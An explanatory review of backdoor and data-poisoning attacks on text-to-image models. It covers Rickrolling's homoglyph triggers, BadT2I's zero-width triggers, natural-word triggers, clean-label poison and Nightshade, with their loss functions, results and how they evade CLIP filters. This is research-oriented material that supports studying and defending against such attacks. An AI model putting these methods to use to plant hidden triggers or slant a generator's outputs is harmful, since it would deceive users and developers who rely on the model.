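# Backdoors and inserted bias in text-to-image models through poisoned training data

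## How image generators learn from captioned images, and how that learning can be corrupted

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, generates an image from a written prompt. It learns from a very large collection of captioned images, most of which its developers collect automatically from the web, and it draws whatever its training has associated with the words in the prompt. In data poisoning, someone places chosen examples in the training data to change what the model later draws. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain word or phrase appears in a prompt. It can also create a consistent bias towards a brand, face or skin tone that users did not ask for.

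### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step and can therefore turn pure noise into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant called latent diffusion. By 2023, almost all leading image generators used latent diffusion (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023).

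Latent diffusion first uses an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to compress a training image $x$ into a small array of numbers, the latent code $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$. A decoder can turn such codes back into images. The code keeps the image's content but drops fine detail that a viewer would hardly notice, which saves a great deal of computation later.

The training program then spoils the code on purpose. It draws a random step number $t$ between 1 and $T$ and mixes the code with random noise $\epsilon$. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, gives the standard formula, which for latent codes reads

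$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls on a fixed schedule from near 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the mixture contains the code at 95 percent of its strength and the noise at 32 percent. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the code is down to 10 percent, and little of the picture remains.

A neural network receives the noisy code, the step number and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise that went in. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the squared error of that estimate small:

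$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $y$ is the caption, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the list of numbers a text encoder produces from it. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network that predicts the noise, $\theta$ the adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over training pairs, noise draws and steps. The double bars with the exponent give the squared length of the difference between the true noise and the estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise, using the user's prompt as the caption, and removes part of it. The decoder converts the final code into an image.

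The caption matters most when the noise is heavy, because the words are then the best clue to the image underneath. The network can then lower its error only by learning what pictures with such captions tend to look like. The loss $L$ does not measure whether a caption is true, so a photograph of a cat captioned "a dog running in snow" changes the weights by the same rule as a correctly captioned photograph. The estimate that minimises a squared error is an average over the training images that fit both the caption and the noisy code. The influence of a false or slanted pair is therefore diluted mainly by pairs with similar captions, and much less by the rest of the collection.

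### How words reach the picture

The text encoder splits a prompt into $M$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Stable Diffusion took its encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one common space of vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the noise-predicting network then link the tokens to regions of the image. Rombach and colleagues write each layer as

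$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau_\theta(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau_\theta(y).$$

$\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's intermediate description of the noisy code, with one row for each of $N$ positions in the image. The three $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The product $QK^{T}$ is an $N$ by $M$ table of scores, one for each pair of position and token. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one, and $V$ holds what each token contributes. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between the image and the prompt. For "a doctor reading a book", the positions where a figure is forming may draw mostly on "doctor", and those near the hands mostly on "book".

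A wrong association can therefore be stored in the text encoder's vectors, the matrices of the cross-attention layers, or the rest of the generator.

### Captions from the web

LAION, a group that publishes open training sets, built one of the best documented collections, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe in *LAION-400M*. Their program collected every image tag with alt-text (the description a browser shows when an image fails to load) from page records in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It dropped alt-texts of fewer than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and duplicates.

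A CLIP filter did most of the remaining work. CLIP converts the image into a vector $u$ and the text into a vector $v$, and the CLIP similarity of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Schuhmann and colleagues discarded every pair with a score below 0.3, a threshold they chose after inspecting examples by eye. About 413 million pairs remained. LAION released them as a list of web addresses with metadata, so each developer has to download the pictures separately.

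Its successor, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The same book explains that curators filter raw web pairs because they are full of spam, boilerplate text and captions unrelated to the image. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that about 50 billion pairs went into the LAION-5B filter. It also shows that the cut-off for CLIP scores is a matter of convention. The English part of LAION-5B used 0.28, while DataComp, another open collection, kept the best 30 percent, which meant a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. A CLIP score is therefore meaningful only relative to the version that produced it.

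This filter removes pairs whose text and picture do not match, but it does not check where a pair came from or why someone published it. That gap matters for poisoning because whoever runs a web page writes its alt-text, which visitors rarely see and which goes straight into the training set unless the developer has a captioning model write new captions.

Developers also return to the web repeatedly for training data. Shan and colleagues report that the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU hours to train, at a cost of about 600,000 dollars. Few organisations want to spend that much on every release, so they fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all built from earlier versions, and companies such as NovelAI and Lensa AI trained public models further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually involves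 far fewer images than the original training, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share. A hundred poisoned images would be about one in every four million pairs in LAION-400M, but one in every thousand in an update of 100,000 pairs.

### Poison samples and triggers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where an attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. For an image generator, a poison sample is an image-caption pair that someone made or altered to poison the training data.

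Dirty-label poison pairs an image with a caption that does not match it, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog, while clean-label poison uses a matching caption. Dirty-label poison is simple to make, but CLIP filters are designed to detect such mismatches. The NIST taxonomy defines clean-label poisoning differently, by the attacker's lack of control over the label. For image generators, a more useful test is whether the caption fits the image, regardless of who wrote it.

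An attacker can make such a pair harmful in two ways. The first is to alter the pixels slightly, so that people still see a dog but the model's image encoder produces numbers typical of a cat. The second is to leave the pixels alone and rely on what the caption omits. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) pairs a picture of a bald president in a red tie with a caption that mentions only a president who is writing. The caption is true, and the omission does not stand out because no caption lists everything in a picture. Naseh and colleagues also kept only pairs that passed LAION's image-caption similarity threshold of 0.3.

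A backdoor makes a model produce an output chosen by the attacker when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. In Gu's general account, the attacker adds the trigger to a small part of the training examples, pairs those examples with the chosen output, and leaves the rest unchanged. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes a second aim: without the trigger, the model should behave like an unpoisoned one. If it does, tests with ordinary prompts will show nothing unusual.

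The trigger for a text-to-image model can be a single odd character, a word, a phrase, or a composite trigger, meaning two or more ordinary words that must occur together. The choice determines who activates the backdoor. In *Tuning Just Enough*, the attacker types the trigger. In their chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the test inputs, as well as the training data, as a general requirement for backdoor attacks. An attacker who uses ordinary words as the trigger does not need to control the prompts, because an innocent user will eventually type "doctor" and "reading" in the same one.

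Some research on diffusion models has instead hidden the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) objects that an attacker cannot access the starting noise on a victim's machine, so success rates near 100 percent in such experiments have little practical value. The objection seems sound for models that people run themselves, but it is weaker when the attacker also operates the service.

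### What the attacker controls

Attacks that go by the name of poisoning make very different demands.

| The attacker controls | What this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few images on the web | Publishing image-caption pairs and waiting for a crawler to collect them | Shan and colleagues |
| A fine-tuning set | Deciding the share of poison and the clean examples around it | Naseh and colleagues |
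| The training procedure | Changing the loss or the denoising steps as well as the data | *TEMPO-Diffusion* |
| The finished weights | Retraining, editing or replacing parts of a model before publishing it | *Tuning Just Enough* |

The attacker in Shan and colleagues can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data and has a copy of an open model, but cannot observe the training. Many papers with "poisoning" in their title or abstract assume a more capable attacker. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models let the attacker modify the denoising steps or rewrite the training loss, and one required poisoning half of the data set. *TEMPO-Diffusion* has "poisoning" in its subtitle, but its attacker collects a data set, trains the entire model and uploads it to a hosting site. The victim downloads the model and uses it to generate extra training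 images for a second model, which becomes poisoned as a result.

Naseh and colleagues list four ways the same poisoned samples could get into a model: an employee with access to the training data adds them, a company slants its own product, someone fine-tunes an open model and releases it, or a crawler collects them from web pages. Their experiments fit the third route best, because they fine-tuned the model themselves and included clean examples that teach it to respond normally to prompts containing only one of the two trigger words. An outsider could publish such clean examples online too, but could not be sure that they would reach the training set in the right proportion.

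Some attacks need no training data in the usual sense. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) groups previous attacks by the part of the model they change. Some replace the text encoder with a compromised one and leave the generator unchanged. Others fine-tune the generator, and a method called EvilEdit edits weights directly, without training or data. The attacker in *Tuning Just Enough* can fine-tune one or more text encoders but cannot access the other components or the original training data.

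An attack that demands more of the attacker, such as access to a model's weights, can still be realistic, because people download models, and small add-on files such as LoRA adapters, from sites where strangers upload them. Such an attack shows a risk to people who download models, but it provides very little evidence about whether a handful of web pages could corrupt the next large release.

An attacker's control is also distinct from their knowledge of the model. White-box access means seeing a model's weights and internal signals, while black-box access means seeing only its outputs. The same terms apply to anyone inspecting a model for backdoors.

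### Inserted bias and inherited bias

Image generators are biased even when no one has attacked them. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured this bias across four generations of Stable Diffusion. They generated 8,000 images for 20 occupations, using five gender-neutral phrasings for each, and had a face-analysis program, DeepFace, label each person's apparent gender. Men appeared in 76.4 percent of the images. In the US workforce figures they used for comparison, the share of women averages about 50 percent across the same occupations. Women make up 48 percent of scientists in those figures, but between 1 and 18 percent of scientists in the generated images, depending on the model.

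DeepFace classifies faces into only two genders, and a single reviewer who checked 50 of its classifications agreed with 48. Errors at that rate could change which gender appears to be the majority in an occupation that is close to evenly split, but they could hardly account for the overall result.

Skin tone shows a similar pattern. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested several newer models with neutral prompts for 12 occupations and found that light skin dominated in most occupations, though it used only ten images per occupation and model.

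Inherited bias of this kind comes from ordinary data and training choices, whereas inserted bias is a slant that somebody added deliberately, with or without a trigger. A single image is not enough to tell which of the two produced it. The natural test is to compare the model with a clean one, but the baseline varies between releases. In Gupta and Brown's data, the male share rose from 77.0 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 81.0 percent in SDXL, then fell to 70.1 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with no suggestion of an attack. The male share for a given occupation also varied with the wording of the prompt, typically by about 10 to 13 percentage points (one standard deviation). A shift of a few points between two releases is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

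### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of generated images that show what the attacker wanted, but papers measure it differently. Shan and colleagues use a CLIP-based classifier to label the object or style in each image, and count the attack as successful whenever the label differs from what the prompt requested. An attack that turns dogs into shapeless blurs can therefore score as high as one that turns them into cats. Clean models score just under 8 percent by this measure.

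Bias rate is the share of images that show a given attribute, and it can be measured in both clean and poisoned models. Naseh and colleagues tested the trigger words "doctor" and "reading" with dark skin as the attribute. They generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts with each of two models, a clean Stable Diffusion 2 and a poisoned copy. The bias rate was 18.2 percent in the clean model, or about 1,090 images, and 80.8 percent in the poisoned copy, or about 4,850. Reporting the second figure alone as the attack success rate would attribute to the attack about 1,090 images that would probably have shown dark-skinned doctors anyway. The increase of 62.6 percentage points better measures the poison's effect. On prompts with neither trigger word, the two models' bias rates were nearly equal, at 7.3 and 7.7 percent.

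The third measure, CLIP similarity, measures how well the images still match their prompts. In the same comparison, the average score for prompts with both words went from 20.2 to 20.1 on the scale that Naseh and colleagues use. Because the prompts do not specify skin colour, an image can change in that respect and match its text as well as before. A stable score therefore shows that the model still follows instructions, but it cannot rule out tampering.

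Naseh and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to count how many images showed a given attribute, because 6,000 images were too many to check by hand. They compared its labels with those of human raters on 500 images per category. For skin colour, LLaVA found the attribute in 87.4 percent of the images and the raters found it in 89.0 percent. For an added object, both figures were 73.4 percent. LLaVA and the raters disagreed on nearly one of these images in ten, but the disagreements in the two directions cancelled out.

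## BadT2I and Rickrolling: hidden triggers in prompts

The two best-known early backdoors in text-to-image models used triggers that a person reading the prompt would not notice. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) used letters that look like other letters, and changed only Stable Diffusion's text encoder. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used a zero-width character. Their attack, BadT2I, retrains the network that predicts the noise and leaves the text encoder unchanged. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) credits Rickrolling with showing that the text encoder is a practical point of attack, and BadT2I with showing that a little fine-tuning is enough to backdoor a large model.

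### A look-alike letter

Struppek and colleagues used homoglyphs as triggers. These are characters that look alike but are stored differently by a computer, such as the Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron in most fonts. In the example behind the paper's name, a user asks for a boat on a lake in a prompt with one Cyrillic o, and the model draws Rick Astley, the singer whose music video is used in an old internet prank.

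The attack needs no images. It starts from two identical copies of the CLIP text encoder. One copy, the teacher $\tau$, stays fixed. Training changes only the other copy, the student $\tilde\tau$, so as to make two quantities small:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(\tau(y_{\text{target}}),\,\tilde\tau(v^{*})\big),\qquad L_{\text{utility}}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(\tau(w),\,\tilde\tau(w)\big).$$

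$X$ and $X'$ are batches of ordinary captions, $v^{*}$ is the caption $v$ with the trigger added, and $d$ measures how far apart two encodings are. The backdoor loss pulls the student's encoding of any prompt with the trigger towards the teacher's encoding of the attacker's target prompt, $y_{\text{target}}$. The utility loss keeps the student's encoding of prompts without the trigger close to the teacher's. Training minimises $L_{\text{utility}}+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backdoor loss.

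The attacker then distributes the student in place of the original encoder. When a prompt contains the trigger, the unchanged image generator receives almost the same encoding as it would for the attacker's prompt. In a milder version, the teacher encodes the user's prompt with one word swapped for an attribute such as "black and white photo", so the subject stays the same and only the style or a detail changes.

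Struppek and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With one whole-prompt backdoor in place, triggered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target, compared with 0.22 in the clean encoder. The images had a CLIP similarity of 30.8 with the target prompt, against 30.3 for images that a clean model generated from that prompt. This small difference means little because the 30.8 figure covers five target prompts and the 30.3 figure covers 35.

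The encodings of prompts without the trigger hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.98 to the originals. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.54. The altered encoder classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with 69.2 percent accuracy, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. The utility loss keeps the backdoor hidden by preserving this normal behaviour. When Struppek and colleagues removed it, triggered prompts matched the target almost perfectly, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 2.2 percent.

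Inserting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100 GPU. Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes worked as well as the Cyrillic letter, and emojis worked too. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger, although their measured strength declined as the number grew. An altered encoder can also affect systems other than the one it came with. When Struppek and colleagues put the encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool for LAION-5B, without further changes, the tool returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

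With some prompts, replacing a single letter still left traces of the original subject in the image, and attribute backdoors sometimes failed to change celebrities' appearance. Struppek and colleagues report no attack success rate because they consider the outcome too qualitative for one.

A user would hardly ever type a Cyrillic o in an English prompt by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert the letter through a tool advertised as improving prompts, or circulate prompts that contain it for others to copy. The victim must also have downloaded the altered encoder, for example from a web address that closely resembles the real one. Struppek and colleagues point out that a program that scans prompts for non-Latin characters could catch the look-alike letters. Such a program would probably miss a trigger such as an acronym.

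The same method has a protective use. Struppek and colleagues mapped words associated with nudity to empty text, which suppressed explicit images for prompts containing those words. Other prompts, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

### Side effects on prompts without the trigger

Struppek and colleagues judged clean behaviour mainly from averages over thousands of general captions. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) instead tested prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target. They used the attribute version of Rickrolling to link a trigger to black-and-white photography. When they then asked the altered model for black-and-white photos without the trigger, some of the pictures came out in colour.

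To measure the effect, Chen and Zhu compared 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures with 120 neutral prompts about the same 20 subjects. Their drift score for a prompt $x$ is $1-\cos(\tau(x),\tilde\tau(x))$, which is zero if the backdoor has not changed the encoding's direction. Average drift was 9.4 times as high for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that targeted blurry photos and 1.5 for one that targeted dogs.

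The images from the black-and-white backdoor also showed the damage. In the worst cases, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell by 0.10, or about a third, while it barely changed for neutral prompts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

Chen and Zhu explain the drift as a local deformation of the space of encodings. Let $\Delta(x)=\tilde\tau(x)-\tau(x)$ be the shift in a prompt's encoding, $x_0$ the target and $\delta$ a small step away from it. Then

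$$\Delta(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta(x_0)+J\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes around the target. The utility loss keeps the shift at the target itself small. Meanwhile, the backdoor loss draws many unrelated prompts towards the same place, and on Chen and Zhu's account the surrounding encodings have to move to accommodate them. Their measurements fit this explanation. Near the black-and-white style, small changes of wording altered the shift more than they did elsewhere, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. General test sets would miss this because very few of their captions ask for black-and-white photographs.

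The evidence for objects is much weaker. With the dog backdoor, CLIP similarity changed by about the same amount for dog-related and unrelated prompts ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst cases still show hidden damage, but the gap is small. The worst 5 percent of dog-related prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 for unrelated prompts. At the 1 percent cutoff, unrelated prompts lost slightly more.

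The damage also depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. Chen and Zhu found very little damage when they trained only the vector of one new token in the encoder. They argue that when the changes to the encoder are broader, disabling the trigger would not repair the drift, because it would not restore the encodings of other prompts.

### Patches, objects and styles

An encoder backdoor can produce only images that the generator can already generate. Zhai and colleagues wanted to change the generation process itself, so they fine-tuned the noise-predicting network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to create three types of backdoor. The pixel backdoor puts a small fixed picture in the upper left corner of the image, the object backdoor replaces one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, and the style backdoor changes the image's style, for example to watercolour.

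The main trigger is a zero-width space at the start of the prompt. This character is invisible on screen, but the text encoder still processes it. *BlackMirror* (2026), which presents a detector, tests BadT2I with the same trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also tests BadT2I with the sentence "I like this photo." as a trigger, but Zhai and colleagues used the sentence "I love diffusion" in their own experiments.

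For the pixel backdoor, the training program adds the patch to an image and the trigger to its caption, and then applies the usual noise-prediction loss. A second, regularising loss keeps clean prompts normal:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)-\hat\epsilon\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen copy of the clean network, and $y$ is a caption without the trigger. This loss grows as the trained network's output on such captions diverges from the clean copy's. The total loss is $\lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{reg}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

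The object backdoor uses the frozen copy in its backdoor loss as well. For a trigger that turns dogs into cats, the loss is

$$L_{\text{object}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z^{\text{cat}}_t,t,\tau(y^{*}_{\text{dog}})\big)-\hat\epsilon\big(z^{\text{cat}}_t,t,\tau(y_{\text{cat}})\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Both networks receive the same noisy picture of a cat, $z^{\text{cat}}_t$. The clean copy gets the true caption, such as "a cat on a sofa". The network in training gets "a dog on a sofa" with the trigger in front, and training pushes its estimate towards the clean copy's. It therefore learns to generate a cat when a prompt contains both the trigger and "dog". Because the clean copy can already generate cats, 250 pairs with cats and 250 with dogs were enough. The style backdoor works similarly, except that the clean copy's caption also includes words such as "oil painting".

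| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not reported | 12.97 |
| Pixel | Landscape patch | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Pixel | Face patch | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Pixel | Patch with the letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style | Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
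| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

A fixed patch was easier to insert than a change of object or style, and none of the backdoors changed image quality much on clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues trained image classifiers to count how often the backdoors worked. The classifiers were over 95 percent accurate for patches and styles but only over 90 percent for objects, so the success rates for objects could be off by several points. The lack of a figure for the clean model matters most for styles, since a clean model may occasionally produce an image that the classifier counts as a black-and-white photo.

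The pixel backdoor took less than two hours to train on four A100 GPUs, or at most about eight GPU hours, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train Stable Diffusion from scratch. The other two types needed four times as many training steps. Pan et al. (2026) later reported in *STEDiff* that they could insert backdoors up to 15 times faster with 82 percent less GPU memory.

The object backdoor affected meanings as well as particular words. Zhai and colleagues never used "puppy" in training, but a request for a puppy produced a kitten when the trigger was present. They also used cross-attention to map which regions of the image were linked to the trigger. In the pixel backdoor, the trigger was linked mainly to the patch. In the object backdoor, it was linked mainly to the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style backdoor, it was linked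 to the whole picture.

Ordinary words proved harder to use as a trigger. When Zhai and colleagues first trained the pixel backdoor with "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They solved this by including parts of the phrase in the captions for the regularising loss, which trained the model to behave normally unless the whole phrase came at the start of the prompt. Naseh and colleagues' clean examples, which contain only one of the two trigger words, serve the same purpose.

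Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. After 10,000 more training steps on ordinary data, the model still reproduced the patch closely. The backdoor quickly disappeared when Zhai and colleagues put the trigger at the start of captions for ordinary images during this training, but a user would have to know the trigger to do that.

### How much of this is data poisoning

Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process, although BadT2I has "data poisoning" in its title. The attacker could be a company hired to train a model, or someone who publishes a backdoored model for others to fine-tune. Shan and colleagues object that earlier backdoors required changes to the denoising steps or the training loss, and BadT2I does change the loss. Its object and style backdoors take their training target from a frozen copy of the network, which an outsider cannot add to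 another developer's training run by publishing images on the web. The object backdoor also uses altered captions for half of its 500 pairs, a share that an outsider could hardly reach in a web-scale collection.

The pixel backdoor is closer to poisoning in the strict sense, because its backdoor loss is the ordinary training loss applied to altered pairs. Zhai and colleagues tried it without the regularising loss, using various shares of poisoned pairs. The model still learned the patch but reproduced it less exactly, and its images for clean prompts were worse. Poisoned pairs alone can therefore create a backdoor during fine-tuning, at least when the attacker chooses how many there are. The experiment does not show how few would be enough in a training set that someone else assembled.

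Rickrolling changes the weights of a finished component and uses no image-caption pairs, so the NIST taxonomy would call it model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Some later work has tried to avoid needing this control over the model. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, lists an attack that, according to its paper's title, causes copyright breaches through data poisoning "without adjusting finetuning pipeline".

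### Triggers that users type themselves

Invisible characters are easy for software to find and unlikely to appear in a normal prompt, so recent attacks have moved towards natural language. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a particular sentence structure as the trigger, so the prompt contains no odd character or word. In tests on another kind of image generator, *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that a simple text filter for gibberish flagged 70 percent of prompts with a Greek omicron but almost none of those with trigger words.

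Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, chose triggers that a user might well type. They asked ChatGPT-4o for common objects and words that go with them, which gave prompts such as "a banana and a hand", "a bicycle and a rider" and "a mouse and a cat". The second noun is the trigger. The attacker can choose any image as the target, and the tests included a plain yellow square and a chessboard.

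A chessboard is unrelated to a banana and a hand, so teaching a model to connect them would normally take a lot of training. Dai and colleagues reduce this mismatch by slightly changing the pixels of the target image. People still see a chessboard, but CLIP scores it as an excellent match for the caption. The changes raised the CLIP similarity of such pairs from 0.18–0.26 to 0.67–0.83, while the genuine pairs in the same comparison scored 0.31–0.34.

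This is still dirty-label poison by the definition used here, since anyone who looked at the pair would notice the mismatch. A filter that only discards pairs scoring below 0.3 would keep it if it used the same version of CLIP. But its score is so far above those of genuine pairs that an upper limit could catch it.

Dai and colleagues report a success rate above 90 percent with ten poisoned samples, and they tested models from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 0.86 billion parameters, to FLUX.1, with 12 billion. Their automatic test is fairly lenient because it counts an image as a success if it resembles the target more than the clean model's picture for the prompt without the trigger. The rate is a share of ten generated images, so each image accounts for ten percentage points.

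The attacker in this study fine-tunes the model and also supplies clean examples of the prompt without the trigger, so the small number of samples does not mean that ten images on a website would have the same effect. The main difference from Rickrolling is who sets off the backdoor, since the attacker no longer needs to get a strange character into the victim's prompt.

### Poison with matching captions

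*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes an attack that removes the visible mismatch between image and caption. It adds almost invisible noise to the images and rewrites the captions with synonyms and a different sentence structure, which together form the trigger. According to its abstract, which gives no figures, the attack has a high success rate, preserves normal image generation and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

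The abstract also describes the attack as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, though the general idea is older. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces clean-label backdoors in image classifiers to 2019 work by Turner and colleagues, and *Kallima* (2022) applied the approach to language models.

The claim is doubtful even for image generators. Naseh and colleagues' 2024 backdoors already relied on true captions. In 2023, Nightshade combined matching captions with subtly altered images, although to corrupt the meaning of an ordinary word rather than to hide a backdoor. The 2026 attack may be the first to combine near-invisible image noise with a hidden text trigger, but that is a narrower claim.

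According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, clean-label backdoors in image classifiers generally need a larger share of poisoned data than attacks that falsify the labels, and still succeed less often. If the same is true of image generators, an attacker who uses matching captions to get more samples past a filter would also need more of them in the training set.

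## Nightshade: corrupting one word with about a hundred images

Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues developed at the University of Chicago, requires only that some altered images and their captions end up in a developer's training set, whereas BadT2I and Rickrolling require the attacker to train or replace part of the model. Nightshade also has no trigger. The attacker picks an everyday word such as "dog" and a second concept such as "cat", and the poisoned model draws a cat when a user asks for a dog running in snow.

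Researchers had commonly assumed that image generators were too big to poison in this way. According to Shan and colleagues, backdooring an image classifier generally requires poisoning more than 5 percent of its training data, and degrading its overall performance requires poisoning 20 percent. Even 1 percent of 600 million pairs would be six million images, far more than an ordinary person could get into a training set.

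### Few pictures for each word

The total size of a collection is a poor guide to how many images it has for any one word. Shan and colleagues treated every valid English noun as a concept and counted these words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B. More than 92 percent of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04 percent of the images, or 240,000. "Dog" appears with about 0.1 percent, or 600,000 images, and "alien" with 0.0087 percent, or about 52,000.

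A model also learns about dogs from photographs captioned "puppy". Shan and colleagues therefore made a second count that included related concepts, meaning those with nearby vectors in CLIP's text encoder. The share of images for "portrait" rose from 0.17 to 3.28 percent, while the share for "fantasy" rose only from 0.040 to 0.047 percent. More than 92 percent of concepts were still linked to less than 0.2 percent of the images, or 1.2 million.

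Shan and colleagues call this property concept sparsity. Clean images dilute the poison mainly when their captions are similar to the poisoned ones, so an attacker who wants to corrupt one word has to outweigh the clean images for that word and related words, but can largely ignore the hundreds of millions of others.

Still, a hundred images are very few compared with 240,000. Sparsity makes the attack more feasible than the dataset's total size suggests, but the results also depend on how much each poison sample changes the model and on whether the developer trains from scratch or updates an already trained model.

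### A first test with mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues began with simple dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats captioned as dogs. They attacked 121 concepts (91 common objects and 30 art styles) in two settings.

In the first setting, they trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. Each model took eight days on an A100 GPU. In the second, they updated three already trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on new pairs from LAION. The paper's main text gives the size of these updates as 100,000 pairs, but an appendix gives 50,000.

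| Setting | Clean images related to each concept, on average | Mislabelled samples | Attack success rate (CLIP) | Attack success rate (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 2,260 | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| Trained from scratch | 2,260 | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Updated | 986,000 | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Updated | 986,000 | 1,000 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

For the updated models, the second column gives the number of images they had learned the concept from before the update. The effects on SDXL were weak at 500 samples and obvious at 1,000.

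In a further test with 15 objects, rarer concepts were easier to corrupt, as the sparsity argument predicts. Counts that included related concepts predicted how easily a concept could be corrupted better than counts of the word alone. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style covers the whole picture, while an object takes up only part of it.

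The test shows that an outsider can poison a model without changing the training procedure, although a CLIP filter would probably catch many of these pairs.

### How Nightshade makes a poison image

An attacker who publishes images cannot know which ones a developer's crawler will collect. Nightshade is therefore designed to get as much effect as possible from each image and to make the images look normal.

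Nightshade is potent because its poisoned samples are consistent. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and style, and their captions mention many other things. Each image-caption pair therefore adjusts the model's weights in a slightly different direction, so the adjustments partly cancel and the model learns slowly. To reduce this interference in the poison, Shan and colleagues choose captions that focus on the target word, as measured by how close the text encoder places the caption to the word. They also direct all the samples for a word towards a single, clearly defined second concept.

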